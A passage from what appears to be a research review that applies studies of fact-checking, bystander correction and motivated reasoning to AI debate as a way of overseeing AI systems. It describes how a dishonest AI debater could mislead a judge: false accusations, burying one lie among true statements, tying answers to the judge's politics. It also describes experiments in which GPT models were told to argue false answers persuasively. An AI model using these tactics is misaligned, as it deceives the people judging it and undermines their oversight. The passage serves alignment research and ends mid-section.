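Fact-checks can reduce support for a speaker when the audience has weaker loyalties. *Fact-Checking Election-Campaign Misinformation* reports an experiment in which 406 people took part in a simulated election between fictional candidates in an unfamiliar country. Fact-checks greatly reduced belief in the candidates' misleading statements. They also made people like the corrected candidates much less and vote for them far less often. An AI debate judge resembles these voters more than Trump's or Le Pen's supporters, because the judge normally has no attachment to either debater.

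However, unfair attacks can still influence people who have no loyalty to a candidate. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024), people read mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Even after seeing a correction, they rated falsely accused candidates lower than candidates who had faced no accusation. The effect was still there up to two days later. A dishonest debater could therefore gain from an accusation that the judge knows to be false.

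The proportion of false statements also matters. Aird and colleagues showed 370 Australians statements by one of two party leaders, Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull, followed by fact-checks. Some participants saw four false statements and four true ones, and their support for the politician did not change. Others saw four false statements and only one true one. Their feelings towards the politician fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and support fell even among people who favoured the politician's party. In a similar US experiment with Trump and Bernie Sanders, feelings fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, perhaps because American politics is more polarised.

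Repeated corrections may change other attitudes too. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022), in *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence in U.S. elections*, showed participants six fact-checks, each for at least thirty seconds. Confidence in the 2020 election rose by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not among Republicans. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) tested a much more intensive treatment, training in the facts just before the 2024 election, and found a substantial and lasting increase in Republicans' belief that elections are sound.

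*Real-time fact-checking can change people's opinion about a candidate* (Wintersieck, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that a fact-check can hurt a speaker during a debate. In it, 321 people watched an edited debate between Chris Christie and Barbara Buono from the 2013 election for governor of New Jersey. In nine versions, a banner at the bottom of the screen rated a candidate's statements as accurate, inaccurate or mixed, and named Fox, MSNBC or PolitiFact as the source.

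When the banner rated a candidate as honest, viewers thought the candidate had performed better and were more likely to say he or she had won. A dishonest rating had the opposite effects. When the banner rated the Republican's statements mostly false, strong Republicans were 12% less likely to say they would vote for him, and independents were 40% less likely. Each version had only about thirty viewers, so estimates for a single party rest on very few people. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that the participants were students and the election was for a state office, where attachments to candidates may be weaker.

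"Half true" ratings had no effect in Wintersieck's experiment. Together with the Australian result, this suggests that people judge a speaker by their overall record, so a liar could get away with one important falsehood by surrounding it with true statements. This would be a serious weakness in AI debate, where one false step can make an answer wrong. Irving and colleagues proposed that a single exposed flaw should lose the debate, which would require judges to behave differently from these audiences.

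### Live fact-checking since 2024

In the June 2024 US presidential debate, CNN's moderators did not correct false claims by Donald Trump or Joe Biden on stage. In September, ABC's moderators corrected Trump four times during his debate with Kamala Harris, according to ABC News' *As Trump and Harris spar, ABC's moderators grapple with conducting a debate* (2024). Axios' *Conservatives cry foul as ABC fact-checks debate* (2024) reports that conservatives accused the moderators of bias. Yet a poll in Boston University's *Moderators should point out factual errors in real time* (2024) had found that 81% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans supported live corrections.

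No published experiment appears to have tested how ABC's corrections affected viewers. *LiveFC* (2024) describes software that checked claims live during a 2024 presidential debate, and compares its verdicts with PolitiFact's. The paper does not test effects on viewers, so Wintersieck's small experiment remains the most direct evidence on corrections that appear during a debate.

### What to ask the judge

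The wording of the question put to judges can decide whether training rewards honesty. Suppose an honest debater exposes a liar's error in front of 100 judges. Eighty of them think the honest debater's answer is true, but sixty still think the liar argued better. The honest debater wins 80% of the verdicts if the judges are asked which answer is true. If the same judges are asked who argued better, the honest debater wins only 40%, and training favours the liar.

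Audience research supports only part of this contrast. Corrections reliably changed factual beliefs and often left liking and votes unchanged, but they had some effect on who people said had won in the studies by Wintersieck and by Nyhan and colleagues. Asking judges who argued better may therefore be less dangerous than asking which debater they prefer, though it could still lead judges to reward style. Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking about the answer itself. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, scores judges on whether their final answer is correct and how confident they are in it.

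AI debate also lacks a neutral party to issue fact-checks, but neutrality may not be essential. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), people's average accuracy rating for fake news fell from 3.31 to about 2.3 after a warning, whether or not the fact-checker shared their politics. The source of the correction also made little difference in Wintersieck's experiment and in the British one.

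A debate judge has no reliable verdict to go by. In most of these experiments the fact-check was right, so a participant who believed every fact-check would have looked like a good judge of evidence. Wintersieck's viewers tended to accept whichever rating appeared on the screen, even though they all watched the same debate. In an AI debate, both sides can claim to be correcting the other, and a judge who believes every correction has no way to choose between them. Manafort's denial comes closest to this situation. Though only a bare assertion, it reversed roughly a third of the fact-check's effect on Trump supporters, and a skilled AI debater could offer the judge a much better argument.

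## Do bystanders learn from watching someone else being corrected?

People who watch one social media user correct another usually come to believe the disputed claim slightly less. But they react in much the same way when the claim is true and the correction is false. A bystander is in nearly the same position as the judge of an AI debate. Both have to decide whether to believe someone else's claim after somebody with no official standing has disputed it.

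Researchers call this effect bystander correction or observational correction. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) argues that correcting a false post can be worthwhile even if it fails to persuade the poster, because the poster's followers may read the correction too. Likewise, an honest AI debater can succeed without persuading its dishonest opponent, as long as the judge sees the error.

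### Corrections in a simulated news feed

The communication researchers Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga have studied bystander correction since 2015. In a typical experiment, participants read a simulated Facebook feed that contains a false health claim. Some also see a correction below it, and everyone then answers questions about the claim. Their 2015 study tested corrections that the platform displayed as "related stories". In *See Something, Say Something* (2018), they used false claims about the Zika virus to compare stories chosen by an algorithm with stories posted by other users. *Social Correction on Social Media* (Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment among the evidence that users' corrections can work as well as a platform's.

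In a 2017 experiment, Vraga and Bode varied the number of corrections and whether they came from another user or from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A single correction from the CDC reduced false beliefs, but a single correction from a user did not. Corrections worked better on people who were more mistaken to begin with. *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media* reports that the CDC's correction became slightly less effective when a user repeated it.

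The evidence on sources is mixed. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, cite a meta-analysis in which corrections by experts worked better than corrections by other people. But the meta-analysis compared different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways. Experiments that vary only the source tend to find that the content of a correction matters more. For example, Vraga and Bode (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, tested World Health Organization graphics that debunked a false way of preventing COVID-19. According to Altay and colleagues, corrections had similar effects whether they came from the organisation or from anonymous Facebook users. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, where neither side has an official label.

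### How much belief changes

Larger experiments have found small effects. Altay and colleagues showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no comments, another saw short user corrections under four of the false posts, and a third saw those corrections with links to fact-checks by news organisations. On a four-point scale, the corrections lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts by between 0.01 points (UK, without links) and 0.16 points (India, with links). Only the Indian result with links was unlikely to be due to chance. British participants hardly believed the false posts even without corrections, so there was little belief for the corrections to reduce.

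Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, found effects of a similar size among 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany. Their estimates are more precise because each participant rated several posts, some with corrections and some without. The posts covered topics such as health, climate change and technology, and the corrections were comments written by real users, such as "Well, this is a blatant lie". The researchers tested three versions of the comments in each country. In eight of the nine cases, perceived accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale. In the ninth, in Italy, it fell by 0.03, which could be chance.

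A typical drop of 0.12 points would be about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Coppock and colleagues found a drop of 10.5 points after professional fact-checks, but they measured belief differently.

Stoeckel and colleagues found no consistent benefit from supporting a correction with a link to a fact-checking site, more likes or more corrective comments. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking reacted much like everyone else. The researchers suggest that readers may simply be responding to a denial that comes after the claim, without examining the argument closely. If AI debate judges did the same, an honest debater would gain little by providing evidence.

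### Replying to a science denier

Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, came closer to the conditions of a debate. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in total, five about vaccination and one about climate change. In the vaccination experiments, participants heard or read a discussion of a vaccine against dysomeria, a disease the researchers had invented. A science denier argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that was not 100% safe. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

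- **No reply:** the advocate for science was absent.
- **Content rebuttal:** the advocate answered with facts, such as how officials test each batch of the vaccine. Schmid and Betsch call this "topic rebuttal".
- **Technique rebuttal:** the advocate exposed the rhetorical trick. Demanding complete safety is an "impossible expectation", because no medical product can meet it.
- **Both:** the advocate used the two rebuttals together.

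Participants rated their willingness to get vaccinated on a 100-point scale before and after the discussion. The table shows the average change in the five vaccination experiments. The last row is an average weighted by group size.

| Participants | No reply | Content | Technique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 German students | −19.9 | −9.0 | −7.6 | −5.6 |
| 164 Germans | −17.0 | −11.8 | −7.0 | −0.7 |
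| 201 Germans | −15.5 | −2.8 | −10.6 | −4.2 |
| 227 Americans | −12.1 | −4.4 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| 921 Americans | −13.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| All five | −14.4 | −4.4 | −5.1 | −2.9 |

Overall, the content rebuttal undid about 69% of the damage, the technique rebuttal 65%, and the two together 80%. The apparent advantage of using both could be due to chance, and it did not appear in the largest experiment. Every group ended up less willing to get vaccinated than before the discussion, even when the advocate gave a full reply.

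The results for climate change were different. The denier made people's attitudes toward climate action less favourable but did not measurably change their willingness to act. Rebutting the denier's techniques reduced the harm to attitudes, but there was no evidence that responding with facts did.

Schmid and Betsch found no sign that rebuttals backfired. In exploratory analyses, the denier did the most harm among US conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, and rebuttals often helped these groups most.

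It is unclear why exposing the technique worked. Participants' answers gave no evidence that they found the denier less persuasive or the arguments weaker, as they should have if they had learned to see through the trick. In one experiment, people who heard the technique rebuttal were even slightly less likely to recognise that the denier was trying to influence them.

The advocate's manner may also have mattered. In the third experiment, the technique rebuttal ended by calling the denier's claims untenable. This rebuttal worked less well than before, and participants rated the advocate's character lower than in the other rebuttal groups. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the line sounded too dismissive and replaced it. But a later study of social media, *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, found that hostility makes little difference to how persuasive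 a rebuttal is, so the weaker result may have had another cause.

These experiments favoured the truth more than an AI debate would. The advocate was always right and always spoke last, so the denier never answered the rebuttal. The experiments also had no group that skipped the discussion, so the researchers could compare the replies with one another but could not be sure that the denier caused the whole drop. They questioned one group again a week later to measure lasting effects, but did not analyse the results because the people who dropped out differed between conditions in how much the denier had influenced them.

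An honest debater could lose an AI debate even after undoing most of the damage from a false argument. Suppose a judge starts 50% confident in the true answer and reacts as these audiences did. A false argument lowers that confidence to about 36%, and a rebuttal using both methods raises it to 47%, so the judge still rules for the dishonest debater. To win, the honest debater would also have to give the judge positive reasons to believe the true answer.

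### Why a refuted claim keeps its influence

Part of this remaining damage may be due to the continued influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from a claim they know to be false. Suppose a news report says that a warehouse fire started in a cupboard full of paint, and a later report says the cupboard was empty. A reader may remember the correction and still say that burning paint caused the thick black smoke.

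A common explanation is that people build a story in which each fact helps explain the others. The paint explains the smoke, so removing it leaves a gap, and people may prefer a story with a false part to one with a missing part. *Correcting What's True* (Vraga and Bode, 2025) mentions another theory, that false information has a lasting advantage because people hear it first. The results of Stoeckel and colleagues suggest instead that casual readers give more weight to whatever comes last. The order of speeches in an AI debate could therefore favour either side, and experimenters should vary it.

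Schmid and Betsch asked about attitudes and intentions, not about how people explained events, so their results are only indirect evidence of the continued influence effect. Participants may also have found part of the denier's case reasonable, since nobody can guarantee that a vaccine is completely safe, and the advocate admitted this.

AI debate may help here because an honest debater defends a rival answer that can replace the false claim, whereas a fact-checker can show that a claim is false without offering an alternative. In the warehouse example, the debater could explain that burning tyres caused the smoke. This is harder when the true answer is only that something is wrong, for instance that a proof contains an error or that a program will crash, because the judge then has to give up a coherent story without getting another.

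### The person who receives the correction

Bystanders may respond better to a correction than the person being corrected. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, ran a field experiment with 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The researchers used automated accounts that looked like ordinary people's to reply politely that the article might not be true and link to the fact-checking site Snopes.

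MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* reports that in the 24 hours after users were corrected, the accuracy of the news sources they retweeted fell by about 1%, the partisan slant of the political content they retweeted rose by more than 1%, and the toxicity of the language in their retweets rose by about 3%. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that a public correction draws people's attention away from accuracy and towards social concerns such as embarrassment. Hostility between parties doesn't seem to explain the result, because the effects were slightly larger when the correction came from someone who appeared to support the same party.

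These effects are small, and they concern what people shared next, not whether they still believed the original claim. A more recent study, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), looked at community notes, which are user-written corrections that the platform displays with a post. It found no clear overall change in how much misleading content corrected users posted afterwards, but among the quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts, the amount rose by 8.3%. Corrections seldom make people believe a false claim more strongly. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) notes that this "backfire effect" has largely failed to replicate on average.

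*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites an observational study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections they received. A researcher who looked only at those users might conclude that corrections achieve almost nothing, and would miss any effect on bystanders.

An AI debate judge could be in the same position as these users if the protocol required a provisional verdict and the debaters then attacked it. None of these studies tested that situation.

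### When the correction is false

Irving and colleagues based AI debate on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Research on bystanders supports part of this premise, because a one-line reply from a stranger can weaken belief in a false claim, which means that refuting a lie can take little effort. But for the honest debater to win, refuting a lie must also work better than attacking a true claim.

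Stoeckel and colleagues tested this by placing false corrections under true posts. The table shows the average change in perceived accuracy on their four-point scale, pooled across the three versions of the comments in each country.

| Country | False posts, correct correction | True posts, false correction |
|---|---|---|
| UK | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Italy | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Germany | −0.13 | −0.12 |

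In all three countries, false corrections did about as much harm to true claims as correct ones did to false claims, with no significant difference between the two.

Vraga and Bode had found the same pattern in a more tightly controlled experiment with 821 students. They used two headlines that people in a pre-test had found about equally implausible. One said, correctly, that the bite of a "zombie tick" could make people allergic to red meat. The other said that fluoride in drinking water was reducing public intelligence, which the fact-checkers had rated false. The person sharing the story called it true or false, and two other users then replied that it was "completely true" or "completely false" and linked to fact-checks. When the replies called a story false, belief in it fell by the same amount whether or not the story was true.

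The students could hardly have done better, because Vraga and Bode had deliberately made the two stories equally hard to believe, attributed both to the same unreliable website, and chosen fact-check headlines that didn't reveal the answer. Only someone who already knew about ticks or fluoride could have told which replies were right. The experiment shows what happens when a judge has nothing to check, so an honest AI debater must try to give the judge something to check.

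Trusting corrections can be reasonable on social media, because people may dispute false posts more often than true ones. In an experiment with 150 Australian students, Vithanage and colleagues found that comments disputing a post were generally more reliable than comments endorsing one. Suppose half of all posts are false, and users dispute 30% of the false ones but only 10% of the true ones. Then 75% of disputed posts are false, and a reader who knows nothing else has reason to trust the correction over the post.

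This shortcut fails in an AI debate because the debaters dispute every answer, true or false. A judge who carried over the habits of a social media reader might side with whoever objected last.

Some posts in the study by Stoeckel and colleagues come close to this case because they carried comments on both sides. In one Italian version, one comment disputed the post and another supported it. Accurate corrections lowered belief in false posts by 0.03 points, which could be chance, and false corrections lowered belief in true posts by 0.08 points. These results give no sign that people can tell which side is right when each only asserts its view. They also don't show that false corrections have an advantage, since the gap is small and the two kinds of correction appeared on different posts.

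Schmid and Betsch tested technique rebuttal only against a science denier, but a dishonest debater could also use it to accuse an honest one of choosing evidence selectively or relying on fake experts. The judge would then have to work out whether the accusation was fair, which may be as hard as the original question. The longer exchanges in AI debate could help if the honest debater uses them to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, such as a line in a source text. Most bystander experiments stop after one round of comments, before anyone could do this.

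## Does motivated reasoning stop people from following good arguments?

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by how strong it is. It makes people rate unwelcome arguments as weaker, but in most experiments those arguments still move their beliefs toward the evidence. In an AI debate, judges who dislike a good argument still reward the honest debater if they accept it, but not if no argument can change their minds.

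### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The classic demonstration is a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. For each study, the students read the result first, then the methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies.

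Each group of students thought the study that agreed with it was better conducted, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other one, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

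The students reported moving apart in this way only after they read the criticism. When supporters had seen only the result of the study that found no deterrence, they said it had moved them 0.7 points against the death penalty. After they also read the details and objections, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. This is worrying for AI debate, where an opponent criticises every argument.

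Later work suggests how criticism could have this effect. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006) reported that opposing views could harden political attitudes. *From political to democratic sophistication* cites their work as evidence that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning.

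Biased assimilation has replicated well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 procedure online with 118 people and found an effect of almost the same size. Their participants also reported moving apart in their views, by more than the Stanford students had. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and people's reports of how much their views on capital punishment had changed also showed polarisation.

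But people may not know how much they have changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's opinions before and after the mixed evidence found that it drove the two groups apart. Some individuals may still polarise, but Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found this to be infrequent.

Guess and Coppock also point out that the original study's participants all read the same mixed evidence, so the study had no comparison group for measuring the effect of that evidence.

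### The skin-cream problem

Whether a study is convincing is partly a matter of opinion. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, instead gave 1,111 American adults a problem with a correct answer. Some saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream and had to say whether people who used it were more likely to get better or worse. The table's numbers for this problem come from Yu and Opfer (2024), *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*. Participants did not see the last column.

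| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Patients who used the cream were less likely to get better than those who didn't, but two shortcuts make the cream look effective. One is to compare how many patients got better with the cream and how many got worse with it (223 against 75). The other is to compare how many got better with the cream and how many got better without it (223 against 107). Because the two groups differ in size, the right comparison is between the share of each group that got better.

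Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime. The rows separated cities with a ban on carrying concealed handguns from cities without one, and the columns showed how many had a fall or a rise in crime. The researchers could make the correct answer favour either side of the gun debate by swapping the column headings.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Kahan and colleagues also gave them a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among the top tenth of scorers, 75% solved the skin-cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem. Skill with numbers helped people when the correct answer suited their politics but made little difference otherwise.

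As a result, the most numerate people disagreed most. Among people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly, those whose politics matched the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among people who answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

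Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people accept the answer a mental shortcut gives them if they like it, and look harder if they don't, but only numerate people can then find the mistake. If they are right, choosing more capable judges for AI debate would make verdicts on divisive questions more partisan.

However, the effect of numeracy has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning in general but no increase with numeracy. Kahan objected, in an exchange published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that this study differed from his in sample size and in how much participants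 varied in numeracy and ideology.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own replication to meet such objections. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice the size of the original, and one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. They asked about gun control and four other divisive subjects. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the political gap was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, although this difference could be due to chance.

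Political bias also varies with the subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* used similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns with 1,114 people, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) did find bias when Germans judged factual claims about climate and migration. It compared each person's accuracy when the correct answer suited the left with their accuracy when it suited the right. The bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so better-informed judges might still have it.

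A clearer presentation can help even when bias remains. Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 people the same kind of problem as a table and as a pair of number lines of equal length, with the share of each outcome shaded. Accuracy was 75% greater with the number lines, whether or not the data agreed with people's politics. An honest debater could help a judge in the same way, by converting the counts 223 and 107 into percentages, 75% and 84%.

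### Opposing groups usually move in the same direction

If motivated reasoning blocked good arguments, unwelcome evidence would have no effect or backfire. Guess and Coppock tested this in three experiments that randomly varied the evidence people saw. In one, about 1,170 Americans watched videos for or against raising the federal minimum wage, which was $7.25 an hour, and then said what they thought it should be. The table shows how the videos changed that amount, after adjusting for participants' earlier answers and backgrounds.

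| Participants | Information for a raise | Information against a raise |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +$1.51 | −$1.38 |
| Independents | +$1.22 | −$1.04 |
| Republicans | +$0.80 | −$1.05 |

All three groups moved toward the evidence, a pattern researchers call parallel updating. The groups can remain as far apart as before because they move in the same direction by similar amounts. But only 226 Republicans took part, and without the adjustment, the estimated effects for them are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

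A second experiment used the death-penalty studies from 1979 but varied how many studies for and against deterrence each person read. Each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale among conservatives and 0.18 among liberals. Each study that found deterrence raised that belief by 0.30 points among liberals and 0.11 among conservatives, though the 0.11 could be due to chance. Both groups therefore seem to have learned more from evidence against their side.

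Every study in this experiment came with criticism and a reply, as in the 1979 experiment. Participants still moved toward the evidence, which eases the concern that criticism gives people an excuse to ignore evidence. As with fact-checks, though, factual beliefs changed more than attitudes did. Conservatives' support for the death penalty fell by only 0.26 points for each study with evidence against deterrence.

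In the third experiment, on gun control, most effects were close to zero. People who considered the issue unimportant moved slightly away from the evidence on one measure, but Guess and Coppock do not treat this as a reliable backfire effect because it disappears when they correct for the number of comparisons.

Other research supports their conclusion. *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, cites a 2019 study by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter as one of many that found corrections generally effective. It describes backfire effects as "exceedingly rare". In the paper's own experiment, conducted in January 2021 with 3,847 Americans, some participants read a fact-check of Donald Trump's claims about election fraud and the rest did not. The fact-check reduced belief in false statements by 0.20 points on a four-point scale and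 increased belief in true ones by 0.12. There was no measurable difference in these effects between people who approved of Trump and people who did not.

False beliefs about fraud in the 2020 election may have persisted because Trump's supporters seldom saw the evidence against them. Around the election, Biden supporters viewed an average of 14.3 web articles that challenged claims of fraud, while Trump supporters viewed 3.5. AI debate removes this obstacle, since a judge who reads the transcript sees both sides.

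An argument's tone may matter more than these averages suggest. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment with counterarguments tailored to the issues each participant cared about most. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, but vitriolic ones pushed them further from the opposing view. This backlash could hurt an honest debater who attacks a belief the judge cares deeply about.

### How different starting beliefs can look like bias

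People with no motive to protect their beliefs can distrust an unwelcome study and still learn from it. Suppose a believer thinks there is a 90% chance that a gun ban reduces crime, and a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance. Both read a report that a ban reduces crime. Before seeing this result, both were 80% sure that the report came from a sound study that found the right answer. They think an unsound study would be equally likely to report either result.

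If the ban works, the chance of getting this report is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it does not, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Let p be a reader's initial belief that the ban works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The same reasoning gives the reader's new trust in the study:

0.8p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

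| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the ban works, before | 90% | 10% |
| Belief that the ban works, after | 99% | 50% |
| Trust in the study, before | 80% | 80% |
| Trust in the study, after | 88% | 44% |

The sceptic now trusts the study half as much as the believer does, which looks like biased assimilation. But the sceptic has moved 40 points toward the study's conclusion, and the believer only 9. Both have reasoned correctly, and neither has a stake in the answer. The calculation also suggests one reason conservatives and liberals in the death-penalty experiment seemed to learn more from unwelcome evidence, since it supported something they did not already believe.

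Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments often cannot show that politics motivated people's reasoning. They face an identification problem, meaning that the same data fit more than one cause. Researchers can randomly assign the evidence people see, but not their politics. Democrats and Republicans already hold different beliefs about gun control, so a gap in how they judge evidence about it may come from those beliefs rather than from a wish to defend their party.

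*Reasoning about climate change* therefore argues that researchers must account for prior beliefs before inferring a political motive. It cites research in which the link between thinking skills and partisan bias disappeared after this adjustment. Yu and Opfer's results fit the same explanation. More numerate people appeared more biased when the researchers grouped participants by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they grouped participants by political identity.

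Even real polarisation need not come from bias. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate mixed evidence fairly can still polarise. The simple calculation above does not produce this result, because two equally trusted reports with opposite findings would cancel out. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* extends such calculations to include people's beliefs about a source's political leaning. It correctly predicted that sources are more persuasive when they make claims that go against their own side. A judge might therefore give extra weight to a debater's admission.

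When Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for prior beliefs, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Some of the remaining effect may be due to beliefs they did not measure. But they asked participants what a table showed, not whether gun control works, so relying on prior beliefs was a mistake, even if it is sensible in everyday life. An AI debate judge who has to decide which answer is true can reasonably use both the evidence presented and prior beliefs.

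### Debaters who come to believe their own side

Randomly assigning people a motive can show that the motive changes their beliefs. Organisers of debating competitions do this when they decide at random who argues for each side. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 experienced debaters at four international tournaments. Debaters learned the topic and their side fifteen minutes before speaking. They then estimated the probability that factual statements were true, some of which would help their case.

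Schwardmann and colleagues found that the two sides' beliefs were the same before the tournament. After debaters had prepared for fifteen minutes, there was a gap of 7 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that helped it. Debaters also became more confident that teams on their side would win in other rooms. After an hour of debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5 points, a reduction that could be due to chance. The gap was about half as large among more experienced debaters, and raising the payment for accuracy tenfold made no clear difference.

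Debaters did listen to their opponents. At the two online tournaments, the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters persuaded themselves partly because they put more effort into arguments for their own side and did not correct for this afterwards. The effect was about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies.

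Judges in an AI debate have no side to defend, so they are more like the adjudicators at these tournaments than the debaters. The adjudicators' factual beliefs fell between those of the two teams, and their answers were somewhat more accurate than the debaters'. Before each debate, debaters' factual beliefs leaned 4.6 points toward the side that matched their politics, but afterwards they leaned only 1.4 points that way. Hearing both sides seems to have weakened this political bias, which the competition did not reinforce.

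Self-persuasion also matters for experiments with human debaters, because someone who has come to half believe a false answer may defend it more naturally. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side did receive higher scores. Self-persuasion may therefore lessen the problem Irving and Askell feared, that human liars would give themselves away.

### How bias changes a verdict

A judge who starts with the wrong belief can still reach the right verdict. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25. In each round, the honest debater's argument multiplies the odds by 3, and the liar's reply divides them by 2. The odds therefore grow by half each round, and after four rounds they reach 1.27, a probability of 56%. A judge who started at 50% would favour the truth after one round, so the wrong starting belief adds three rounds.

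Suppose the judge discounts unwelcome arguments, so that the honest debater's argument multiplies the odds by only 1.5 while the liar's reply still divides them by 2. The odds then shrink by a quarter each round, and after four rounds the judge gives the truth only a 7% chance. Every good argument still moves this judge toward the truth, but longer debates make the verdict worse.

AI debate needs judges who give unwelcome evidence nearly as much weight as welcome evidence. In the minimum-wage experiment, Democrats responded to unwelcome information about 91% as strongly as to welcome information, and Republicans about 76% as strongly. Both differences could be due to chance, and in the death-penalty experiment people seemed to respond more to unwelcome evidence. For factual questions like these, the larger problem seems to be the beliefs people start with. Experiments on AI debate can test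 this by using judges who begin with false beliefs.

Most of this research concerns politics, where people have unusually strong reasons to protect their beliefs. Kahan and colleagues point out that very few factual questions become symbols of group identity, and that Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections. A question about a computer program or a chemical reaction will rarely threaten a judge's identity, unless a debater trained to win learns to tie one answer to the judge's politics.

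## Does being right help an AI persuade when nobody answers it?

An AI model arguing alone persuades unsure listeners of a false answer about as easily as a true one. Being right helps more when listeners feel confident, mainly because people who are confident in the correct answer are hard to talk out of it. Researchers call the difference in success between arguing for true and false answers the truth advantage. Measuring it without an opponent gives a baseline for AI debate, because any larger advantage in a debate would have to come from adding the second debater.

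### Advisers assigned a true or false answer

The most direct evidence comes from four preregistered experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser and answered those five again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct.

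The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. The fifth tested how persuasive it was by having it always disagree with the participant's original answer, and it succeeded if the participant switched.

In Experiment 1, the last question was one the participant felt especially unsure about, with confidence averaging 21%. Participants switched 76% of the time when the adviser defended the true answer and 82% of the time when it defended the false one, a difference that could be due to chance. The table compares this result with those for questions participants felt confident about.

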